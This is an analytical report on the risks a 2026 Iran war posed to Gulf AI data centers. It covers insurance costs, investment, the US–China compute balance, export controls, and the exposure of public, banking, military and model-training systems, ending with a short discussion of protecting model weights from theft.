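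Owners can buy war-risk insurance separately, usually as part of a "political violence" policy that also covers terrorism and riots. The insurer charges a percentage of the insured value each year. If it expects a 2 percent chance of an attack that destroys a fifth of the site, it must charge at least 0.4 percent of the site's value to break even. It will charge more because one war could bring claims from many sites at once. Insurers together can probably provide only a few billion dollars of war cover for a single site, which would leave most of a $50 billion campus uninsured.

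DGA consultants predicted in March that insurers would scrutinize Gulf data centers more closely, and by October EnterpriseAM reported a "sharp increase" in insurance costs for AI projects there. It gave no figures, and insurers quote privately for sites this large, so it is hard to tell how much premiums rose. There is also no good public evidence on how many insurers withdrew cover altogether.

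Governments can cover the remaining losses. Israel, for example, pays for war damage to buildings from a public fund. Gulf states already bear much of the risk through their sovereign wealth funds. MEPEI notes that these funds can absorb a shock on their own balance sheets, while smaller companies may not be able to.

Lenders generally bear losses after the owners do. If investors put up $20 billion of a $50 billion site and banks lent the rest, an uninsured loss of $10 billion would fall on the investors, as long as they could keep paying the interest. A second attack could cost the banks money too, so they are likely to want war insurance or a state guarantee before they lend.

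### An example: the price of a 2 percent risk

A one-gigawatt AI site costs at least $50 billion including chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. If there were a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that destroyed a fifth of that value, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $200 million a year. At full load the site uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the expected loss would be about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

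Data centers pay about 7 cents a kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi, while American industrial customers paid a little over 8 cents on average in 2025. A 2 percent risk would cancel the whole saving on power.

The result depends heavily on both guesses:

| Yearly chance of attack | 5% of value destroyed | 20% destroyed | 50% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $12.5 million (0.1¢) | $50 million (0.6¢) | $125 million (1.4¢) |
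| 1% | $25 million (0.3¢) | $100 million (1.1¢) | $250 million (2.9¢) |
| 2% | $50 million (0.6¢) | $200 million (2.3¢) | $500 million (5.7¢) |
| 5% | $125 million (1.4¢) | $500 million (5.7¢) | $1.25 billion (14¢) |
| 10% | $250 million (2.9¢) | $1 billion (11¢) | $2.5 billion (29¢) |

The figures in brackets are the cost per kilowatt-hour. One or two drones that damage chillers and a few racks would probably destroy less than 5 percent of a data center's value. Several missiles in the server halls could destroy half.

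There is no reliable way to choose the row, but the 2026 war gives a starting point, since Iran directly hit about 8 percent of the UAE's data centers. If another war had the same hit rate, a 2 percent yearly risk of being hit would imply about a 25 percent yearly chance of war. But Iran has threatened Stargate UAE by name. If Iran had a 50 percent chance of hitting that campus in a war, a 4 percent yearly chance of war would produce the same 2 percent risk.

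The example overstates the risk because it keeps the site's value at $50 billion, although chips lose value quickly. If the building is worth $11 billion and the $39 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, the site is worth $30.5 billion on average over that period, and the expected loss falls to $122 million a year.

Downtime raises the expected loss again. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a gigawatt each year. If an attack stops the undamaged four-fifths of a one-gigawatt site for six months, the owner loses another $5.3 billion in revenue. At a 2 percent annual chance of such an attack, that adds $107 million a year to the expected loss. AWS's Gulf regions have been down for much longer than six months, so this estimate may be too low.

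Uncertainty probably costs more than either. Investors who can't tell whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent will ask for a higher return. If they want one extra percentage point on $50 billion, the project has to earn another $500 million a year, more than twice the expected loss in the original example. MEPEI reports that President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told an investment conference in Miami that there was a "risk premium" on the Gulf because an enemy might blow up its data centers.

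The example also omits deaths, customers' losses and the cost of protecting the site. On the benefit side, it omits the Gulf's main attraction, which is speed. If a site there opens a year earlier than one stuck in an American grid queue, it brings in about $13 billion of revenue a year sooner. Even if only a tenth of that is profit, that profit would cover more than six years of expected losses. A company that needs a gigawatt immediately could sensibly accept a 2 percent risk if it has no quicker option at home.

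### What investors did

Tahir Gok, an independent data center consultant, and other analysts told EnterpriseAM in October that work had generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf. Some projects were late because of worldwide competition for data center equipment, and others because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

Khazna, G42's data center company, avoided such shipping delays on the Abu Dhabi campus by buying equipment early. It had hundreds of pieces in weatherproof storage on site before the war, its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Buying early also put a larger amount of expensive equipment within range of Iranian missiles. Jasmin said customers had wanted to know whether Khazna was still committed to building.

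Delay can be as expensive as damage. If a builder has spent $10 billion when work stops for six months, and capital costs 8 percent a year, the pause costs $400 million, or two years of expected losses in the example above.

Continued construction is weak evidence that investors think the Gulf is safe. A builder that has spent $6 billion on a $10 billion project would still gain by spending the last $4 billion, even if the war has cut the finished site's value to $5 billion. New commitments are better evidence, and they are more mixed.

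In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, of which only $2 billion was new. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the whole sum would pay for about 200 megawatts of AI data centers, and some of it will go to other things. Amazon said it would provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia's first AI zone by 2028. Both companies are staying in the region, but neither has promised anything close to the size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

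Gulf investment has been steadier. A week after the Amazon strikes, the Canadian investment company Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to MEPEI. Yasir al-Rumayyan, who runs Saudi Arabia's fund, said, "We measure our returns not in quarters, but in decades." MGX raised $49 billion in July for AI deals, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, and Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion. MGX can invest its money outside the Gulf, so its fund is stronger evidence of the region's appetite for AI than of confidence in local sites.

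Foreign investors are divided. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that some were "going ahead almost as intensely as before" while others preferred to wait. Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned Middle East investments. Gok has heard from several international developers that their boards have become more cautious. He cautions that the war is not the only reason, because investors still doubt whether Gulf data centers will find enough customers.

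Companies rarely announce decisions not to build somewhere, so the public record probably understates how much investment the Gulf has lost. Some of that investment may go to neighboring countries. Two Egyptian companies, Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and A15, committed an initial $400 million over the summer to win data center business, less than 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

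### OpenAI's unsigned lease

OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus and eventually use 1 of its 5 gigawatts. In September, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company still hadn't signed a lease. OpenAI told Fattah and colleagues only that it was "continuing to make good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" in the UAE. The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

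The war may not be the main reason. OpenAI has also turned down an expansion of its Texas site, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. None of those places is near a war. Over the same period, OpenAI reached 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, years ahead of its target, and contracted 3 of them in 90 days. It may therefore need Abu Dhabi less than it did in 2025.

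OpenAI hasn't left the UAE. On November 2 it announced a partnership with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreement covers software for planning oil production and running the business, not the data center lease.

Khazna said in August and September that it would deliver the campus's first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. In late October The National still expected them this year but found it unclear how far the work had progressed. By early December, no signed lease or completed handover appeared to be public. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers." If that happened, the loss would fall mainly on the Gulf's state-backed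 companies and funds, even without an Iranian strike on the site.

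## Would a regional war strengthen China in AI?

A war in the Gulf would probably help China only slightly in AI, because few of the world's AI chips are there. A war over Taiwan could help it much more by stopping the flow of new chips to American companies, though it would also hurt China's economy more than America's. People who expect China to gain may think that only the American side would lose compute, that Gulf governments would change suppliers, or that Chinese companies would move in after American ones left. Others worry that chips would go missing, or that Washington would use up weapons it needs in Asia.

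### How much compute the United States could lose

Data centers operating in the six Gulf states together draw about 1.06 gigawatts. The American total is less certain. Knight Frank put world capacity at about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the United States used 45 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2024. Together, these figures imply about 27 gigawatts for the United States. If Iran destroyed every data center in the Gulf, the United States and the Gulf together would lose about 4 percent of their capacity.

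That share may not grow much. The rating agency S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030, less than 2 percent of the world's capacity, Khaleej Times reported in October. It expects the United States and Canada to build 70 percent of new capacity over the next four years. If world capacity reaches 150 gigawatts by 2030, which fits S&P's percentages, the United States would have about 90 gigawatts, including Canada's additions.

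| Case | Gulf | United States | Share lost without the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating now | 1.1 GW | 27 GW | 4% |
| 2030, S&P's forecast | 3–4 GW | 90 GW | 3–4% |
| 2030, with all 5 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 1.9 GW | 8 GW | 90 GW | 8% |
| 2030, with everything planned in the Middle East (JLL) | 18 GW | 90 GW | 17% |

The last row is very unlikely, since JLL itself expects the whole Middle East to reach only about 6.4 gigawatts by then.

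China is far enough behind the United States in AI compute that these losses would not put it ahead. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. If the United States lost 4 percent of its share, the ratio would fall to 4.8 to one, and if it lost 17 percent, to a little over four to one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites later Epoch data that put China lower, at about 11 percent of AI compute measured by power.

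American companies would also make up the loss quickly. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, replacing 4 percent would take less than two weeks and replacing 17 percent about eight weeks. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year, replacing 17 percent would take more than five months, so the loss of the Gulf's compute would matter more.

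Chip counts support a similar conclusion. Export approvals with published limits allow the Gulf a total of 370,000 chips through 2028. Depending on the model, each has the computing power of roughly 2.5 to 5 of Nvidia's older H100s, the standard analysts use for comparison, so the total is equivalent to 0.9 to 1.9 million H100s. A single American site under construction for OpenAI in New Mexico should hold the equivalent of 5.1 million by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The UAE could end up with many more chips, though, because its newest approval has no published limit.

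A strike that destroyed only a small share of American compute could still delay a leading developer's next flagship model by months if the developer were training it in Abu Dhabi. No company has announced plans to train a flagship model there, and OpenAI had apparently not signed its lease by early December.

Losing the Gulf as a place to build would also delay American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, if the future users of the 5-gigawatt campus all had to wait an extra year for power at home, they would lose more than $25 billion, though $25 billion would buy less than one gigawatt of AI data centers.

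### What a Gulf war costs China

The war in the Gulf also hurts China. Before the war, China got about half of its imported crude oil from the Middle East and about a quarter of its LNG from Qatar. It also bought most of Iran's oil exports, which the American naval blockade is meant to stop. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz hurts China's economy more than America's, because the United States exports more energy than it imports.

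Little of that harm reaches Chinese AI. Chinese power stations run mainly on coal, most of it mined in China, and gas supplies only about 3 percent of the country's electricity, so data centers can keep running even as fuel prices rise. Helium is a more direct problem for Chinese chipmakers because Qatar was a major supplier. Beijing moved in July to stop its own helium exports, which suggests that officials were worried. China's dependence on Gulf energy gives it a good reason to want the war to end, but it is weak evidence that the war is slowing Chinese AI.

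### Chips in return for distance from China

Until 2025, Washington barred large GPU sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* reports that G42 and Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment and give up Chinese technology platforms to get American chips. The UAE also promised to match its spending on data centers at home with investment in American ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

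Washington released the chips slowly. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6 percent of that.

The July 2026 rule went much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets companies ship advanced AI chips without a license to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its cloud business Core42, and to eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Shipments to anyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies, still need a license. The Commerce Department also intends to look favorably on license applications involving the investment fund MGX. Among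 its reasons, it cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, so in this case the war brought a Gulf state closer to Washington.

Saudi Arabia doesn't have the same standing as the UAE. Humain holds a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the license "may be ephemeral." She thinks the UAE's closer defense ties explain part of the difference. The UAE also hosts an American export control officer who works with local authorities against smuggling, and it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

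Qatar has since received a bigger fixed allowance than either neighbor, in a deal that came eight months after Iran struck Ras Laffan. Companies may ship up to 300,000 advanced chips there through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI," for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) Two-thirds of the chips are for data centers that American companies operate, and the rest are for Qatar's state AI company, QAI.

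### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 lose their license-free status on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department renews it. The rule requires them to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to keep the status, but it doesn't define the quoted phrase. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the most sensitive business under a separate American board, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

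Washington's purpose is just as unclear. It may want a set date to check for leaks to China, something to trade for Emirati investment, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring G42. The Emiratis have some leverage because their funds are large investors in American AI companies.

The eight American companies face no such deadline. If G42's status lapsed, chips could still go to Abu Dhabi, but American companies would own more of them. The UAE would therefore lose some control over AI at home, while the United States would lose very little compute.

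The bargain could still help China if Washington pushed too hard. G42 sells "sovereign AI," which governments can run under their own legal control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer, because American investigators with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold abroad. Some customers in Africa and the Middle East might then consider Chinese suppliers, though China's laws raise the same worry.

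### Would Gulf states buy Chinese chips instead?

Before the war, Yacoubian and Zabin of CSIS called China a viable alternative supplier for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the war gave both countries a new reason to consider it. Advisers in Gulf capitals now ask whether alliance with Washington protected their countries or made them targets, according to Farsakh of CSIS. The Responsible Statecraft article argues that the Gulf lost its only technological hedge when it dropped Chinese providers, because Iran attacked Amazon's data centers but not Chinese ones.

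Iran has a reason to spare Chinese property, since China buys most of its oil. But the Gulf has 124 operating data centers, according to Al Bayan, and Iran left nearly all of them alone, so its restraint toward a few Chinese sites is weak evidence that it was deliberately avoiding them. Huawei equipment inside a G42 campus also probably wouldn't protect a site that OpenAI and Oracle were using.

Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington without moving much technology investment elsewhere. Purchases since the strikes fit that forecast:

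- In August, Humain, AMD and Cisco said their new AI systems were running in Saudi Arabia. They still aim for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).
- In October, Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more GPUs. The 84-megawatt plan includes 50 megawatts for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
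- Humain also works with the American companies Qualcomm and Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports.

Humain is spreading its chip orders, but mostly among American companies. AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approvals as Nvidia's, so buying them protects Humain from a shortage at Nvidia but not from the US government withholding approval.

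Switching to Huawei would also be slow. Developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, and a data center's racks, cables and cooling are built around particular machines. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies. He favors closer American ties with the Gulf, but these technical constraints support his claim.

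Huawei may not have enough chips to sell to the Gulf. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips to buyers in China, Goel reported in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Those applications may exaggerate demand, because buyers facing a quota tend to ask for more than they need. Even so, Chinese companies seem to want far more chips than Huawei can make, which would leave few for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

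### Chinese companies already in the Gulf

The bargain limited what G42 and Humain could do, but Chinese companies didn't leave the region. Huawei still runs cloud services from Saudi Arabia. Alibaba opened its second data center in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the UAE made its deal with Washington, according to Al Bayan. Two of Abu Dhabi's large state funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China.

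Chinese companies have a better chance of winning Gulf customers in ordinary cloud services than in advanced AI, because hosting a bank's records or a shop's website doesn't need the best chips. Amazon's two Gulf regions are still mostly out of service, and some customers must keep their data in the country. Those in the UAE could move to Alibaba, but also to Microsoft, Oracle or a local company. Amazon hasn't said where its former customers went, so outsiders can't tell how many moved to Alibaba. If American companies left the Gulf, Chinese ones could replace them fastest in ordinary cloud services. So far the American companies are staying, and Amazon still plans to open a Saudi region by the end of 2026.

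Chinese AI models can gain influence in the Gulf without Chinese data centers, because developers in China publish many of their models for anyone to download, and the models run well on Nvidia chips. K2 Think, which G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen model. This influence would continue whatever happened to the region's data centers, and it might grow if a war cut Gulf developers off from American cloud services.

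A rule of November 16, 2026, makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad by tightening checks on overseas data centers that sell large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters also need new licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. No Gulf state is on that list, which good relations with Washington may explain as much as good security does.

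### Missing chips

China already gets restricted chips without a war. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed resale "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). The case now under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

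Grunewald and Fist (2025) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the range of their estimate was very wide. The US government approved half that many for G42 and Humain together in 2025. Stealing all of those chips would have given China about as many as smugglers brought in over six months of 2024.

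A war could still make diversion easier. After a strike, inspectors may be unable to enter the building for months, and an owner can write off servers that someone then sells as scrap. Cargo that avoids the Strait of Hormuz is handled by more people along the way. The UAE is a major shipping hub, and the July rule describes joint work against illicit networks that might use it to divert goods. Large thefts are hard to hide if someone checks serial numbers. No public report describes chips going missing from the damaged Amazon sites.

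Chinese engineers would learn little from studying a stolen GPU, because they already have Nvidia chips to take apart and can learn little from a finished chip about how to run the factory that made it. Copied model weights would be far more valuable to a rival, and they would be hard to guard during a hurried evacuation.

Licensing decisions have affected China's supply more than any plausible theft in the Gulf could. The Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Most or all were Nvidia's H200 or AMD's equivalent, and the H200 does roughly as many calculations per second as the H100. If China has 15 percent of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, those chips would increase its stock by about a third. That would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from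 5 to 3.7, a larger change than losing the Gulf's entire planned capacity would cause. But it is unclear how many of the chips have shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

### Interceptors and attention

A Gulf war may affect China's position in AI through its effect on Taiwan's defenses. By May 6, about 2,050 of Iran's ballistic missiles had failed to get through. If Patriot batteries stopped half of them, firing two interceptors at each, they would have used about 2,050 interceptors. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest kind in 2025, and at that rate replacing them would take more than three years. Gulf states fired some of the interceptors from their own stocks, but they now want replacements from the same factory that Taiwan wants interceptors from.

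A shortage of American missiles could make an attack on Taiwan look less risky to Beijing. It would matter less in a customs quarantine, which is meant to avoid missile fire. In the CSIS wargames of an invasion, long-range anti-ship missiles were more decisive, and the American side ran out of them within about a week. They are built on the same production line as some of the cruise missiles that the United States can use against Iran. A smaller American stockpile makes a war over Taiwan somewhat more likely. Beijing's choice would also depend on much else, including its economy, so the stockpile alone can't show how likely a war is.

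There is less evidence that the war has distracted Washington from AI. Commerce officials issued the UAE rule, the November restrictions and the Qatar deal while fighting or talks with Iran continued. Private companies pay for most American data centers, so military spending doesn't directly reduce the money available to build them. The longer-term worry is that new data centers in the Gulf will give the United States more to defend. Yacoubian and Zabin at CSIS point out that AI is drawing Washington deeper into a region that its national security strategy treats as less important than before.

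### What a Taiwan war would do to the balance

A war over Taiwan would initially hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. In 2025 TSMC earned about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America and less than a tenth from customers in China. American export controls have already forced Chinese companies to rely partly on domestic chips.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that China's economic output would fall more than twice as far as America's in a regional war. China would probably also lose access to Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking chemicals, and the parts and service that keep its Dutch lithography machines working.

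China's own chipmakers could supply a modest number of AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI chips with older lithography machines because export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. High-speed memory is also scarce. By its specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, so producing 600,000 a year would add roughly half a million H100 equivalents annually.

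The table shows how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would change if the United States got no new chips. The calculation uses Stanford HAI's world total, American and Chinese shares of 75 and 15 percent, and an assumed chip failure rate of 9 percent a year in both countries.

| Years after deliveries stop | China adds 0.5 million a year | China adds 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
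| 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.9 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

At Huawei's planned output, China would need about eleven years to catch up, and at four times that output it would need four years. American companies have installed far more chips since Stanford HAI's count, so catching up would now take longer. China's factories might also produce much less during a war because of sanctions and shortages of imported materials.

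Analysts disagree about whether a regional war would strengthen China partly because they disagree about how soon AI will matter most. Even with no new chips, the United States would keep a large advantage if the next two years decide who leads, but in a decade-long contest the side that can still make chips would gain every year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. He treats this as a reason to keep export controls. But most of Nvidia's output depends on Taiwan, so the United States could lose much of this production advantage in a war there.

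Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached the opposite conclusion about export controls in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025). He argued that China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't buy their best chips, so he would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on TSMC. Selling China more chips might make war less likely, but it would also reduce the American lead if war came anyway. Thompson's argument assumes that chips would strongly influence Beijing's decision about going to war, although China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed.

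Chips made in America could matter more than either policy. If TSMC's first Arizona fab made a tenth of the GPUs it could make in an emergency, American companies would gain more than twice as much new compute as China would from Huawei's 600,000 chips. But until a packaging plant opens in Arizona, American companies would struggle to get even that many finished.

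## Which critical AI systems are at risk, and does military use make their data centers targets?

The harm from losing a data center depends on what runs there as much as on how many chips it holds. The whole Gulf has too little compute to change the balance between the United States and China, but one building there could run a city's licensing system or a bank's payments. If it were lost, the harm would depend on how soon the work could restart elsewhere and how people managed in the meantime. The table's two middle columns are rough judgments, and the last column records evidence from the war.

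| System | Restarting elsewhere | Managing without it | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government services | Slow if the data has to stay in the country | Phone lines and service counters, with long queues | Iran hit Amazon's sites, while Abu Dhabi's TAMM uses Microsoft's cloud |
| Banking and payments | Hours for an app with a copy abroad, longer for account records | Cash, cards and branches | Four UAE banks had intermittent outages |
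| Military targeting and intelligence | Quick if another military site has room | Human planners, working more slowly | No public evidence either way |
| Training a leading model | Weeks or months to find enough chips | People keep using the existing model | No developer has reported losing a training run |

### Public services

TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government app, offered more than 1,150 services by July 2026, according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026). Its language model answers people's questions and helps fill in their forms.

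The language model is the easiest part of Abu Dhabi's system to replace, because engineers could connect another one or people could go back to menus. If the city lost its records, though, nobody could renew a license at all. AWS's customers mostly lost servers, storage and databases in March, so a government whose only backup is a spare AI model would be prepared only for the less serious failure.

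TAMM also has a helpline and works with in-person service centers and agencies that visit housebound people, according to Microsoft's *From potholes to personalization*. These could not handle all of the app's 10 million transactions a year, or about 27,000 a day. If a clerk finished 30 a day, replacing the app would take about 900 clerks. Most license renewals can wait a week, but a medical referral or a visa problem at the airport often can't. Marks wants Gulf governments to keep non-AI backups for visas, health care, emergency response and financial transactions.

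Abu Dhabi also wants its data to stay in the UAE. It has given 35,000 civil servants Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on terms that keep all the AI processing there. This gives the government more control over its data in peacetime, but in a war it keeps the processing in a country under attack.

The war has not yet tested TAMM, because neither Microsoft nor the Abu Dhabi government lists Amazon as a supplier. But Microsoft is on both target lists that Iran published in March.

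### Banking and payments

Four UAE banks reported intermittent outages affecting mobile apps and phone banking after the March strikes. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) found it unclear whether the damage at Amazon had caused them. A Reuters report in The Times of Israel cites one person familiar with the situation as saying that the AWS outages affected some banking operations. The timing also makes a link likely.

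Vibin Shaju of the security company Trellix told The National that the incident mainly disrupted the connections between services and left core systems intact. If so, customers' money was safe, but some customers couldn't view their accounts. They could still get by for a few days with cash, cards and branches.

Account records are harder to move than a bank's app because two copies that disagree about a payment are worse than one copy that is temporarily offline. AI matters less here than the records. Banks use it largely to spot fraud, and a bank that lost its fraud model could fall back on fixed rules, such as a limit on each payment, though it would then block more honest customers and miss more fraud.

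### Military and intelligence work

The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract. It has placed 205 orders worth a little over $7.2 billion, according to an official cited in MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reports that the Pentagon opened bidding in September 2026 for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion.

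Some of the Pentagon's AI helps choose targets. Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which added Anthropic's Claude model in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A Washington Post story carried by The News International reports that the US military used Maven, with Claude inside it, to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

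Claude runs on AWS (Fortune, 2026), but the connection between the Amazon strikes and American targeting is weaker than this suggests. Fortune's claim that the Pentagon's cloud runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps is only partly true. The Intercept (2026) reported that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served from Iowa and Virginia, and that Oracle has Pentagon sites in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon also has Pentagon-only regions but doesn't publish their locations. Google says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and networks cut off from the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is.

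American rules also make it unlikely that the damaged Gulf buildings stored much for the US military. Cloud contractors have to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They think that if the military used the Gulf sites at all, it was more likely running AI close to the fighting, where delay matters, than storing data. Maven seems to have little need to run nearby, because people checking a target list won't notice an extra fifth of a second.

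Klonowska and Schmitt found no public information on whether the strikes disrupted American military work. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also found nothing public to show whether the sites were supporting military operations. The Pentagon official told MeriTalk that his agency is increasingly trying to bring cloud services closer to commands outside the United States, so strikes in a later war could affect military work differently.

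A strike on one data center would probably interrupt Maven for much less time than it would take to remove Claude from military systems. Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless planned to keep it in military systems for up to six months, and Olson writes that removing it would take months.

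### Training leading models

If a war destroys a training site, a recent copy of the unfinished model stored elsewhere limits the loss. Training software saves its progress regularly. For a model with a trillion weights, a full save takes up roughly 12 terabytes, because the software stores about three 4-byte numbers for each weight. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send that to another site in about 16 minutes, so a developer could do it several times a day and lose only a few hours of training.

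The developer would then need another cluster, which might have to be very large. The Intercept reports that Anthropic built Claude partly at an Amazon site in Indiana with 500,000 chips. The public would notice nothing at first because the existing model would keep working. No leading models are known to have been trained in the Gulf, so the 2026 war provides little evidence about this kind of loss.

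### Theft of model weights

A trained AI model's weights are small enough to steal. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in under 15 minutes. Theft is harder to undo than the destruction of a site, which the developer can rebuild, because the thief keeps the copied model and needs only a few servers to run it.

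If a strike cuts the power, the model weights in GPU memory are lost, but the copies on the drives remain. Those drives may be easier to steal if cameras and door locks stop working while firefighters, engineers and salvage crews come and go. Encrypting the drives removes most of this risk, as long as the owner keeps the keys somewhere else, because a thief then can't read the weights.

Model weights are harder to guard during an evacuation. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit slows a theft enough to give staff time to notice it. Evacuating a data center quickly means moving huge amounts of data at once, so staff might lift such a limit when they have the least time to check who is copying what.

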